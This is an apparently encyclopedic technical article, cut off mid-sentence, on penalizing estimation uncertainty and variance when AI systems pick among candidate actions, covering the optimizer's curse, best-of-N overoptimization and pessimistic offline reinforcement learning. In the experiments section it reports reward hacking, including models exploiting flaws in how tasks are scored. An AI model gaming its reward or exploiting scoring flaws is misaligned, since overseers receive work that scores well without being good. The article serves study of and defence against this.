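# Penalizing uncertainty and variance when an AI selects among candidate actions

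## Why choosing the highest-scoring action favors overestimated ones

Many AI systems choose what to do by generating several candidate actions, scoring each one and carrying out the one with the highest score. A chatbot may draft sixteen answers and send one, and a robot's software may simulate fifty arm movements and execute one. Each score is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The system may therefore choose an action because it overestimated it, and some overestimated actions do damage. Uncertainty penalties lower an action's score when that score is based on little evidence. Variance penalties lower it when the action's results could vary widely. Related rules leave the scores unchanged and limit how hard the system may search for a high one.

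### Scores, policies and selection

An action's score is its estimated reward. Its true reward is how good the action really is, which the system can't observe directly. Experimenters need a proxy for true reward, such as expert review or independently written tests. Wahi (2026) warns against treating any such proxy as an oracle in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

A policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are answers to a question. A reward model is a separate model that predicts how highly people or an automatic checker would rate an answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The reference policy is the trusted starting point, often the language model before it was optimized against a reward model. The reference policy's coverage is the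 probability it assigns to good actions.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. The system draws N candidates from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, without any training. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round, the policy produces actions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The common setup for chatbots, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a copy of the reference policy. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-N, the standard formula for this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 6 for a thousand candidates and about 10 for sixty thousand. Selection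 pressure increases with N in best-of-N and with the divergence in reinforcement learning.

### The optimizer's curse

The problem predates reward models. Smith and Winkler (2006) wrote *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysts, who rank a company's options by estimated value and recommend the top one. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average), because choosing the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated.

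Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most as high as B's, so W's overestimate (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B is fixed before anyone makes an estimate, so its overestimate averages zero, and W's must average zero or more. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased; the errors need not be independent or follow a particular distribution.

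The size of the shortfall does depend on such details. Suppose several options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with the same standard error, which is the typical size of an error. The winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten. The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best one often scores highest without being overestimated. With three options spaced one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, and the procedure still picks the best option 73% of the time. The original article reported an average disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all options share also do less harm, because raising every estimate equally doesn't change which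 option wins.

The problem is worse when some scores have larger errors than others. Suppose there are one hundred actions, all with a true reward of 0. The system has plenty of evidence about ninety of them, and their scores have a standard error of 0.1. It has little evidence about the other ten, whose scores have a standard error of 1. The highest score among the ninety averages about 0.25, and the highest among the ten averages about 1.5. One of the ten is selected more than 99 times in 100, although they make up only a tenth of the list, and its score is entirely error because its true reward is 0. The obvious correction is to subtract from each score a margin that grows with its standard error.

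### From disappointment to damage

In that example the wrong choice costs nothing, because all hundred actions are equally good. The optimizer's curse predicts disappointment, and disappointment is compatible with selection being useful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this exact for the simplest case, in which estimated reward equals true reward plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. Of every unit by which an action's estimate exceeds the average, the part that is real is

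Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the true rewards do, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so under this kind of noise, harder selection keeps raising the true reward, but by less than it raises the scores.

True reward can fall only if the errors are related to the quality of the actions. Suppose the example is the same except that the ten poorly understood actions have a true reward of −0.5. We draw N actions at random from the list and keep the one with the highest estimate.

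| Candidates drawn | Chance that a poorly understood action wins | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 7% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 23% | −0.12 |
| 100 | 92% | −0.46 |

Comparing two candidates helps a little, because the worse actions score lower on average. Comparing a hundred is about nine times as bad as choosing blindly, because the highest score among many candidates tends to come from the group with the widest errors. This is overoptimization, in which selecting too strongly for estimated reward lowers true reward. Many authors call it reward hacking, but others also use that term for gaming a score without any loss of quality.

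Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the general condition for problems whose answers are right or wrong. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher average score and wrong answers the larger spread. Averages decide small contests and spreads decide large ones. The turning point lies near

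N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ).

When the averages are one unit apart and the standard deviations are half a unit apart, the formula gives about 7 candidates. If the gap in standard deviations is 0.3 instead, it gives about 260. The formula is an approximation for large N, so the first figure is rough, but it explains why one reward model can seem safe at a hundred candidates while another fails by ten.

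This rise and fall does not always happen. Wahi gives the counterexample of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of selection does any harm. Yano and colleagues also describe cases in which accuracy rises steadily, falls steadily, or falls before it rises. The effect of selection depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed across answers, which its average accuracy does not show.

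### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements, using GPT-3 language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the people. Its scores counted as true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. True reward rose and then fell, both under best-of-N and under reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-N results fit

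true reward = d(α − βd),

where α measures the early gain and β the later damage. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The team settled on this form after seeing data up to a thousand candidates and then tested it successfully at sixty thousand. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Since simple noise cannot produce a fall, they put most of it down to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the model will go on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

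Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and asked how much selection a given amount of data can support. They varied the number of labeled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For their smallest reward model, this peak tracked the square root of log M almost perfectly (R² = 0.992). Log M fit nearly as well (R² = 0.990), so the data do not determine the exact form, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M. Their theory implies that the KL divergence should also grow only like the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. More data therefore allow harder selection, but each further increase requires much more data than the last.

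Both experiments treat one model's evaluation of another model's answers as the truth. Yano and colleagues avoided that by using mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They used six publicly available reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had a higher average score, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, the combination that makes accuracy fall as N grows. Accuracy did fall in some settings. The researchers also turned their formula into a stopping rule, which uses only the scores to estimate where accuracy will start to fall and stops sampling there. The rule improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-N declined, but not where more candidates kept helping.

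These results measure rated quality or correctness, not harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm, using simulated robots. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored each for progress and safety. The researchers then deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator, such as 10 centimeters of noise in the predicted positions of objects, while the robot acted in an accurate simulator. Safety violations included touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

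Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 with the faulty scorer raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate scorer would have lowered violations to 4.5%, so selection still helped on average, but most of the safety gain was lost to scoring errors. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with a scorer that exaggerated the arm's response to commands, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The authors picked those tasks because they showed the effect, and each figure rests on 50 episodes, so the results show that more candidates can make outcomes worse but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

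Reinforcement learning can optimize much harder against a reward model than best-of-N can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a widely used Chinese reasoning model, reports that training against a reward model for helpfulness led to reward hacking, which could show up as worse performance on complex reasoning. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents with access to software tools exploit flaws in how a task is scored. DeepSeek-V3 exploited them in under 1% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 12 to 16%. The two models share a base model, but only R1-Zero went straight from it to reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less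 than the one before.

### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

A penalty on "uncertainty" or "variance" can refer to any of three conditions, which call for different rules.

Estimation uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about an action's true expected reward. For example, a restaurant with only three reviews, all five stars, may be excellent or may have been lucky with its first guests. A hundred more reviews would mostly settle the matter. The ten poorly understood actions have more of this uncertainty than the other ninety, and it causes the optimizer's curse.

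Outcome variance, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of an action's possible results when their probabilities are known. Someone who bets ten dollars on a fair coin knows the odds exactly but still can't tell whether they will win or lose. Watching more tosses does not reduce this uncertainty, although *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something new about the situation sometimes can. Penalizing outcome variance is a way to be cautious about bad luck and does not correct errors in the score.

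Unfamiliarity is distance from the training data. A forager who learned to recognize mushrooms in one country may, on holiday in another, pick one that looks just like an edible kind from home. The forager may feel no doubt, but the experience behind that confidence does not apply there. Some methods count unfamiliarity as part of estimation uncertainty, since the missing data would fix both, but *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) argues for treating it separately, as an "unknown-unknown". The distinction matters in practice because the usual measurements can miss unfamiliarity. A common way to detect estimation uncertainty is to train an ensemble (several models for the same job) and see whether they disagree. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the models don't automatically disagree on inputs far from the training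 data, so they may agree and all be wrong.

Choosing the highest-scoring action also pushes a system toward unfamiliar actions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. The decision that the model scores highest has a predicted value of at least three quarters of the best achievable outcome, but its actual value is zero. Past data contained few decisions like it, so the model's large error on them hardly affected its measured accuracy.

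An action can meet any of the three conditions without being harmful. The restaurant with three reviews may be the best in town, the bet can cost ten dollars at most, and most unfamiliar actions are harmless. Deleting the only copy of a family's photographs is harmful, but it is a familiar action with a certain and well-understood result, so a rule that penalizes uncertainty would not lower its score.

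Khattar and colleagues found two kinds of unsafe choice in their robots. In some, the scorer had predicted the violation, but the movement still scored highest because its progress on the task outweighed the safety penalty. This can happen even with a perfect scorer, and giving safety more weight can fix it. In others, the scorer had predicted no violation. With noisy object positions, they reran the selection on recorded decisions and excluded every movement the scorer predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. An uncertainty penalty could catch such a choice only if the scorer's mistake came with a measurable sign, such as a wide margin of error or a disagreement between models.

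## Choosing by a lower confidence bound

The simplest uncertainty penalty subtracts a margin from each score before comparing the scores. The system picks the action a with the largest value of

r̂(a) − b(a),

where r̂(a) is the action's estimated reward and b(a) is its margin for estimation uncertainty. This difference is the action's lower confidence bound, a value that its true reward probably exceeds. The margin is usually λ standard errors, where λ is the penalty weight. Suppose one restaurant averages 4.6 stars over hundreds of reviews, with a margin of 0.1, and another averages 5 stars over three reviews, with a margin of 1. Their bounds are 4.5 and 4, so the rule picks the restaurant with hundreds of reviews.

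### The guarantee

Suppose every score lies within its margin of the true reward r(a). Let â be the action that the rule picks, and let a* be any action we want to compare it with, such as the best one. Three steps bound the loss:

1. r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â), because the score of â is too high by at most b(â).
2. r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*), because the rule preferred â to a*.
3. r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*), because the score of a* is too low by at most b(a*).

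Together they give r(â) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*). The chosen action is worse than a* by at most twice the margin of a*, however wide the other margins are. Because a* can be any action, the rule does nearly as well as any action with a narrow margin. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give a version of this proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and regard the result as folklore.

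Choosing the action with the highest score has a weaker guarantee. If g is that action, the same reasoning gives r(g) ≥ r(a*) − b(a*) − b(g). The bound on the loss now also depends on b(g), the margin of the chosen action, which is often wide.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between choosing by average and choosing by lower confidence bound with two actions whose true rewards are 1 and 0. Each observed result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the system has many results for the better action but only one for the worse. Choosing by average picks the worse action about 16% of the time, and collecting more results for the better action does not help. With the margins that Chen and colleagues use, set for a 5% chance of error, the lower-confidence-bound rule makes this mistake about once in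 70,000 tries.

### How wide to make the margins

Of the hundred actions in the earlier example, ten have standard errors of 1 and ninety have standard errors of 0.1. The table shows how often the rule selects one of the ten at different penalty weights, first when all hundred actions have a true reward of 0 and then when the ten have a true reward of −0.5.

| Penalty weight λ | Chance that one of the ten wins, all true rewards 0 | Same chance, the ten at −0.5 | Average true reward, the ten at −0.5 |
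|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% | −0.46 |
| 1 | 74% | 40% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 19% | 5% | −0.03 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.3% | −0.001 |

A margin of one standard error (λ = 1) is too small because the highest of ten errors averages 1.54 standard errors. The best-scoring of the ten candidates therefore has an average lower bound of about 0.54, compared with about 0.15 for the best of the ninety. With λ = 2, the average bound for the best of the ten falls to −0.46, so that candidate usually isn't selected.

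The penalty can change which action is chosen only if the margins differ between actions. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) points out that subtracting the same margin from every action leaves the ranking unchanged. Raising λ does not change this. A system that is equally uncertain about all its candidates will still carry out the one with the highest score, even if they are all dangerous.

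The proof also needs the margins to hold for all actions at once, because the system chooses after it has seen the scores. A margin of two standard errors covers a single score about 95% of the time. Among a hundred independent scores, at least one falls outside its margin 99% of the time, and the highest score is an especially likely one. Chen and colleagues therefore widen the margins as the number of actions grows. For A actions, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and n(a) observed results for action a, they use

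b(a) = √( 2 log(4A/δ) / n(a) ),

where δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. At δ = 5% this is 4.2 standard errors for a hundred actions and 6.0 for a million, so the cost of considering more candidates is small. Other margins do not depend on the number of actions at all. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, describe one for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, with λ = √(5d log(1/δ)). That comes to about 12 with only ten features.

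Margins this wide are safe but often wider than necessary. In the table, λ = 2 already removes most of the damage, although at least one margin nearly always fails. Designers therefore tend to tune λ, and *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2022) warns that results can be highly sensitive to it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system chooses by the scores alone as λ approaches zero, but picks whichever action appears most often in its data, regardless of score, as λ becomes very large.

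### When no good action is well understood

A bound of 2b(a*) guarantees little if every good action has a wide margin. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) considers a system that starts with some data and then makes many decisions, learning from each result. If the system has no data on the best action, the lower-confidence-bound rule may never try it. In that case, the system never collects the evidence that would narrow the margin, and it incurs the full loss on every decision.

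Missing good actions in this way makes the AI less capable. The rule can also cause harm when all the well-understood actions are bad, because it will choose one of them over an untested action that would have been safe.

### When the margins leave out part of the error

Margins may be too narrow if the assumptions behind them about how rewards behave are wrong. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) compares two ways to build margins for ranked lists of items. Bayesian margins start from a prior, a distribution describing what the designer believes before seeing the data, and are more practical when a good prior is available. Frequentist margins don't use a prior and are more robust because they rest on fewer assumptions, though the data must still reflect the rewards that matter.

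Suppose a reward model has a systematic error of up to e(a) that its margins leave out. Repeating the three steps then gives

r(â) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*) − e(a*) − e(â).

The last term is the hidden error of the action that the system picked, so this rule has the same weakness as choosing the highest score. If a reward model overrates long answers, more training data of the same kind would shrink its standard errors, and therefore the penalty, without correcting the overrating. This is the most serious limit on the rule for AI systems, since Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in true reward in their experiments to this kind of error.

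### When the lowest plausible reward rejects every candidate

Even if the true reward lies within the assumed class, judging each action by its own worst case can throw away useful information. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves this for answers that are either acceptable (reward 1) or unacceptable (reward 0). The designer knows a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one, and has training prompts, each with several answers marked acceptable or unacceptable. For each new prompt, the system draws candidate answers from a reference policy and must return an acceptable one.

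The pessimistic rule keeps every reward function that fits the training data and rates at least one candidate acceptable. It then gives each candidate the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns to it. This works well in some problems, such as when the answers have a known order from safest to riskiest and every answer up to an unknown cutoff is acceptable. If any candidate is acceptable, the safest one must be, so all the remaining functions rate it acceptable and the rule picks it.

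Their counterexample has two possible answers, A and B, to every prompt. A is acceptable on every prompt except possibly one, which is unknown. B is acceptable on that prompt and may or may not be acceptable on the others. When both answers are candidates for a new prompt, only A is acceptable under one remaining function, while under another this is the exceptional prompt and only B is acceptable. The lowest reward is therefore 0 for both answers, and the rule has no basis for choosing. This does not contradict the earlier guarantee, because each answer's reward could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the bound allows a loss of 1.

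Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem by training a comparator on pairs in which exactly one answer is acceptable, instead of learning separate rewards. In the example, the comparator can learn that A beats B, and can also learn the exception if that prompt appears in the training data. The prompt will probably appear there unless it is rare, in which case the comparator will seldom be given it. The pessimistic rule, by contrast, gives the exception full weight however rare it is.

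For a new prompt, the comparator judges every pair of candidates, each win earns a point, and the system returns the candidate with the most points. Suppose B candidates are unacceptable, at least one is acceptable, and the comparator is right whenever it compares an acceptable candidate with an unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate then scores at least B, because it beats every unacceptable one. Each unacceptable candidate can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it scores at most B − 1, and the winner must be acceptable. This holds even if the comparator makes mistakes between two acceptable or two unacceptable candidates.

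The method needs enough candidates to include an acceptable one. If the reference policy produces acceptable answers at least 10% of the time and the designer tolerates a 2% failure rate, the theorem requires 47 candidates, or 1,081 comparisons per prompt. The required training data grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. The result is purely theoretical and still assumes that the true reward function belongs to the designer's set. It shows that a system can sometimes determine which of two actions is better without being able to confirm that either is acceptable.

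### Shrinking the scores instead

A Bayesian would object that the penalty corrects the scores in the wrong way. In a passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior and ranking the options by their posterior means, the average true values that remain plausible after seeing the data. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an action has a score v with standard error s. Its posterior mean is then

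m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

The formula shrinks every score toward m, and it shrinks uncertain scores most. With m = 0 and τ = 0.3, a score of 1.5 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 0.12, while a score of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1 shrinks only to about 0.23. The second action, whose score is more certain, now ranks higher without any penalty.

If the prior is correct, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse completely. An action's posterior mean is its expected true reward given the data, even if the system used the same data to pick the action. The action with the highest posterior mean therefore has the highest expected true reward, and a further penalty that changed the choice could only lower the average result. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) found in simulations that choosing by posterior mean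 did better on average than subtracting a margin from it, although the simulated problems came from the same prior that the method assumed.

Shrinkage and penalties also lead to different choices about untested actions. Aouali and colleagues note that when each action has its own separate prior, the posterior for an action with no data is its prior. If every tested action has done worse than the prior mean m, a system that chooses by posterior mean will try an untested action, while one that chooses by a lower confidence bound will usually stay with the best tested action.

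One reply is that the prior may be wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) observes that people usually reflect their ignorance by choosing a prior wider than the true spread of values, which leaves some of the selection effect in place. In the hundred-action example, all the true rewards are 0, so any prior with a positive τ is too wide. One of the ten poorly understood actions wins about 6% of the time if the designer assumes τ = 0.3 and about 70% of the time if the designer assumes τ = 0.5. A prior can also be wrong about which actions are good. If the ten actions are poorly understood because sensible people avoid them, a prior that treats all hundred alike will overrate them.

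The other reply is that harm may matter more than an equal amount of benefit. For example, an action whose reward has a posterior mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 is better on average than an action with a known reward of 0.1. But if negative rewards count double, the uncertain action's average falls to about −0.11, and the known action is better. A strict Bayesian would build this extra weight into the rewards themselves. Designers whose reward model was trained on ordinary ratings and lacks this weight can use a penalty as a cruder substitute.

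Petrik and colleagues show that whether to penalize uncertainty depends on the goal. They seek a limit, holding with high probability, on regret, which is how far the chosen action falls short of whichever action turns out to be best. Penalizing uncertainty can increase regret even in very simple problems, because the uncertain actions it avoids may turn out to be excellent. Minimizing regret suits a film recommender better than a system that can delete files, whose designer might instead want the highest reward that can be guaranteed with 95% confidence. If the posterior is a bell curve, the best single action for that goal is the one with the highest posterior mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, which is a lower confidence bound.

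### Whether pessimism beats optimism

Xiao and colleagues raise a different objection, which does not rely on a prior. They studied batch bandits, in which a system gets a fixed number of noisy results for each action and then picks an action. Their rules add α/√n to each action's average result, where n is the number of results for that action, and pick the action with the highest total. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero picks the action with the highest average, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favors actions with few results.

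They proved that all these rules are minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the adjustment is no larger than a valid margin. No other rule therefore has a much smaller worst-case loss. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest results. The pessimistic rule misses that action if it is actually the best, and the optimistic rule may choose it if it is actually bad. These two mistakes can produce the same regret, but they are not equally serious if one forgoes a benefit and the other does damage. A worst-case analysis of regret ignores that difference.

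The pessimistic rule does well when the data cover at least one good action thoroughly, while the optimistic rule does well when the data cover all the bad actions thoroughly, so that any actions that remain uncertain are good. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem, even when compared only with minimax-optimal rules.

The condition that favors optimism is much rarer when there are many actions. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the other five have one result each. The pessimistic rule then has the smaller guaranteed upper bound on loss at least 99.6% of the time. That figure compares guarantees, not actual losses, but simulations gave similar results. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each performed best in half the problems. As the number of actions grew, pessimism soon became the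 best rule in nearly all of them. The simulations measured average reward in artificial problems and did not model harm separately.

The pessimistic rule does better than both the optimistic rule and choosing the highest average under a criterion that accounts for each problem's difficulty. Xiao and colleagues divided each rule's loss by the error that a good estimator would make in predicting the best action's value, given which action is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of results. For the other two rules, it can grow without any such limit. The criterion formalizes the guarantee of 2b(a*), since a rule needs a small loss only where the best action's value is easy to predict.

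Rashidinejad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring the worst-case loss over problems in which the best action makes up at least a fraction 1/C of the data. When C is at least 2, the pessimistic rule's loss is at most about √(C/N) with N results, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no rule can do substantially better. Choosing the action with the highest average can lose nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the best action makes up over 90% of a very large dataset. When the best action makes up more than half of the data, ignoring the scores and choosing the most common action works better than the pessimistic rule. Its loss shrinks exponentially as the data grow, and no single way of setting the pessimistic rule's margins matches that while also staying near-optimal when good actions are rarer.

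## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

A lower confidence bound can be used to make a single choice, but many AI systems make a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. One inaccurate score can distort all the choices that lead up to it. This problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a car company's driving logs, instead of by experimenting, which would be expensive, dangerous or unethical.

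Imitation learning also doesn't need experiments, but because it copies the recorded behavior, it rarely does much better than the people or programs that produced it. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can favor the better actions and join the start of one attempt to the end of another. To do this, it has to estimate the results of sequences of actions that nobody tried.

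### How one overestimate spreads

Most offline algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. A state is the situation the system is in. The algorithm calculates these values with the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the highest Q(s′, a′) available in the next state s′.

If the next state is uncertain, the algorithm averages over the possibilities. Many versions also multiply the second term by a discount factor γ just below 1, so later rewards count for less.

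Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor or a ramp. The corridor leads straight to the customer, for a reward of 6. The ramp leads to a ledge, where the robot can either jump or turn back and deliver late, for a reward of 2. The logs contain many trips by both routes but no jumps. A jump would wreck the robot, for a reward of −10, but the value model has no data on jumping and happens to predict 9.

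The update starts from the last step. The highest value at the ledge is 9, so the ramp also gets a value of 0 + 9 = 9, which is higher than the corridor's 6. The robot therefore climbs the ramp and jumps. Every recorded trip up the ramp earned 2, but the update used the highest value at the ledge instead of those totals. In a longer task, the false 9 would spread to every state from which the robot could reach the ledge. An agent that learned by trial and error would jump once, record the −10 and correct the estimate, but an offline algorithm collects no new data that could correct it.

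### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a margin for estimation uncertainty at every step, before the error can spread. Their algorithm works backward from the last step of the task:

1. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a margin Γ(s, a), which is wide where there are few records.
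3. It moves any result outside the possible range of rewards to the nearest possible value.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result, and that result becomes the state's value in the calculation for the step before.

The table applies this to the robot. Rewards run from −10 to 10, and the margin for jumping has to span that whole range because the dataset has no records of jumping.

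| Action | True value | Value without pessimism | Margin | Value with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back at the ledge | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Jump off the ledge | −10 | 9 | 20 | −10 |
| Take the ramp | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Take the corridor | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ledge is now worth 1.5, so the ramp is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the robot takes the corridor.

The guarantee requires every margin to be valid, which means that the estimate in step 1 is off by at most Γ(s, a) for every state and action at every step. In a task with H steps, the learned policy's expected total reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most

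2 × E[ Γ(s₁, a₁) + Γ(s₂, a₂) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H) ],

where the average E is over the states and actions that the best policy would go through. The robot's best policy takes the corridor, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the margin of 20 for jumping does not enter into it. With a single step, this is the guarantee of 2b(a*) for the lower-confidence-bound rule.

Jin and colleagues split the loss into three parts to show why only the best policy's path matters. The first part adds up the errors along the learned policy's path. This part can be very large, because the optimizer's curse applies to whole paths as well as to single actions. Subtracting valid margins removes the overestimates, so this part can no longer add to the loss. The second part adds up the errors along the best policy's path. The best policy depends only on the environment, so chance errors in the data can't bias it toward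 overestimated actions. Each value on its path can be too low by at most twice the margin, which gives the bound. The third part, for failing to pick the highest value, is zero or less because step 4 always picks the highest value.

The same proof works with any other policy in place of the best one, so the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy whose path the data cover thoroughly. The data need not show what happens when a robot jumps if that policy never makes it jump. Earlier theories often assumed that the data covered every state and action. In *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, Yin and Wang (2021) assume only that every state and action on one optimal policy's path has some chance of appearing in the data. They call this arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning.

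Covering a whole path is still a lot to ask, because the margins add up. If the best policy takes 100 steps and each has a margin of 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 100. Narrower margins help. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a simple margin for an action with n records is about H/√n, leaving out constants and logarithms. Yin and Wang replace it with about

√(Var / n) + H/n,

where Var is the variance of the reward plus the next state's value. If an action always has the same result, the first term disappears. For a 20-step task and 10,000 records, the margin falls from about 0.2 to about 0.002. Outcome variance matters here because the value of an unpredictable action takes more records to pin down.

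In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) estimate a policy's average reward as the lowest value consistent with the data, within a chosen distance. This is the least pessimistic of all estimates whose chance of being too high shrinks at a given rate or faster as data accumulate. Computing it is NP-hard in general, and the running time of their method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, although the method worked in their tests on small standard problems.

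### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, make a more general case for pessimism. Let f(π) be a policy's true value and f̂(π) its estimated value. If we choose the policy with the highest estimate, our loss compared with the best policy π* is at most

min over π of [ (f(π*) − f(π)) + (f(π) − f̂(π)) ] + max over π of [ f̂(π) − f(π) ].

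The first part is small if at least one good policy isn't underestimated by much, but the second is small only if no policy is overestimated by much. Pessimism leads to more underestimates and fewer overestimates, which is usually worthwhile because only one good policy needs an accurate estimate.

Their example resembles the earlier one with a hundred actions. One good action gives a reward 99% of the time and appears 10,000 times in the data, while 999 bad actions give a reward 1% of the time and appear once each. At least one bad action almost certainly gave a reward on its only trial, so choosing the action with the highest average reward nearly always picks a bad one.

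Longer tasks resemble this example, contrived as it looks, because each policy is like one action. With only 20 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, policies that always take the same action in a given state. Most of these policies are bad, and the data can cover only a tiny share of the total.

Buckman and colleagues also bound the loss of algorithms that subtract only a share α of the full margin. If a near-optimal policy has a margin of 1 and the widest margin of any policy is 20, the bound is about 21 when α = 0 (no pessimism), 11.5 when α = 0.5 and 2 when α = 1. These are worst cases, and Buckman and colleagues expect an α between 0 and 1 to be best in general.

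Experiments tested pessimism on four simplified Atari games with 500,000 recorded moves each. Without pessimism, the algorithm did well when the moves had been random and poorly when they came from a skilled player, because a skilled player's records contain little information about bad moves. Imitation did better the more skilled the player was. The pessimistic algorithm copied skilled players and improved somewhat on less skilled ones. The exception was Freeway, where pessimism sacrificed a lot of reward: it barely improved on imitation, while the algorithm without it played almost perfectly on some datasets. Each result comes from only three trials.

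### MOPO, MOReL, CQL and EDAC

Nobody knows how to compute valid margins for large neural networks, so practical methods use substitutes. Four of the best-known methods appeared in 2020 and 2021.

MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, first trains an ensemble of models that predict the next state and reward. It then trains a policy inside these models, using the reward

r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

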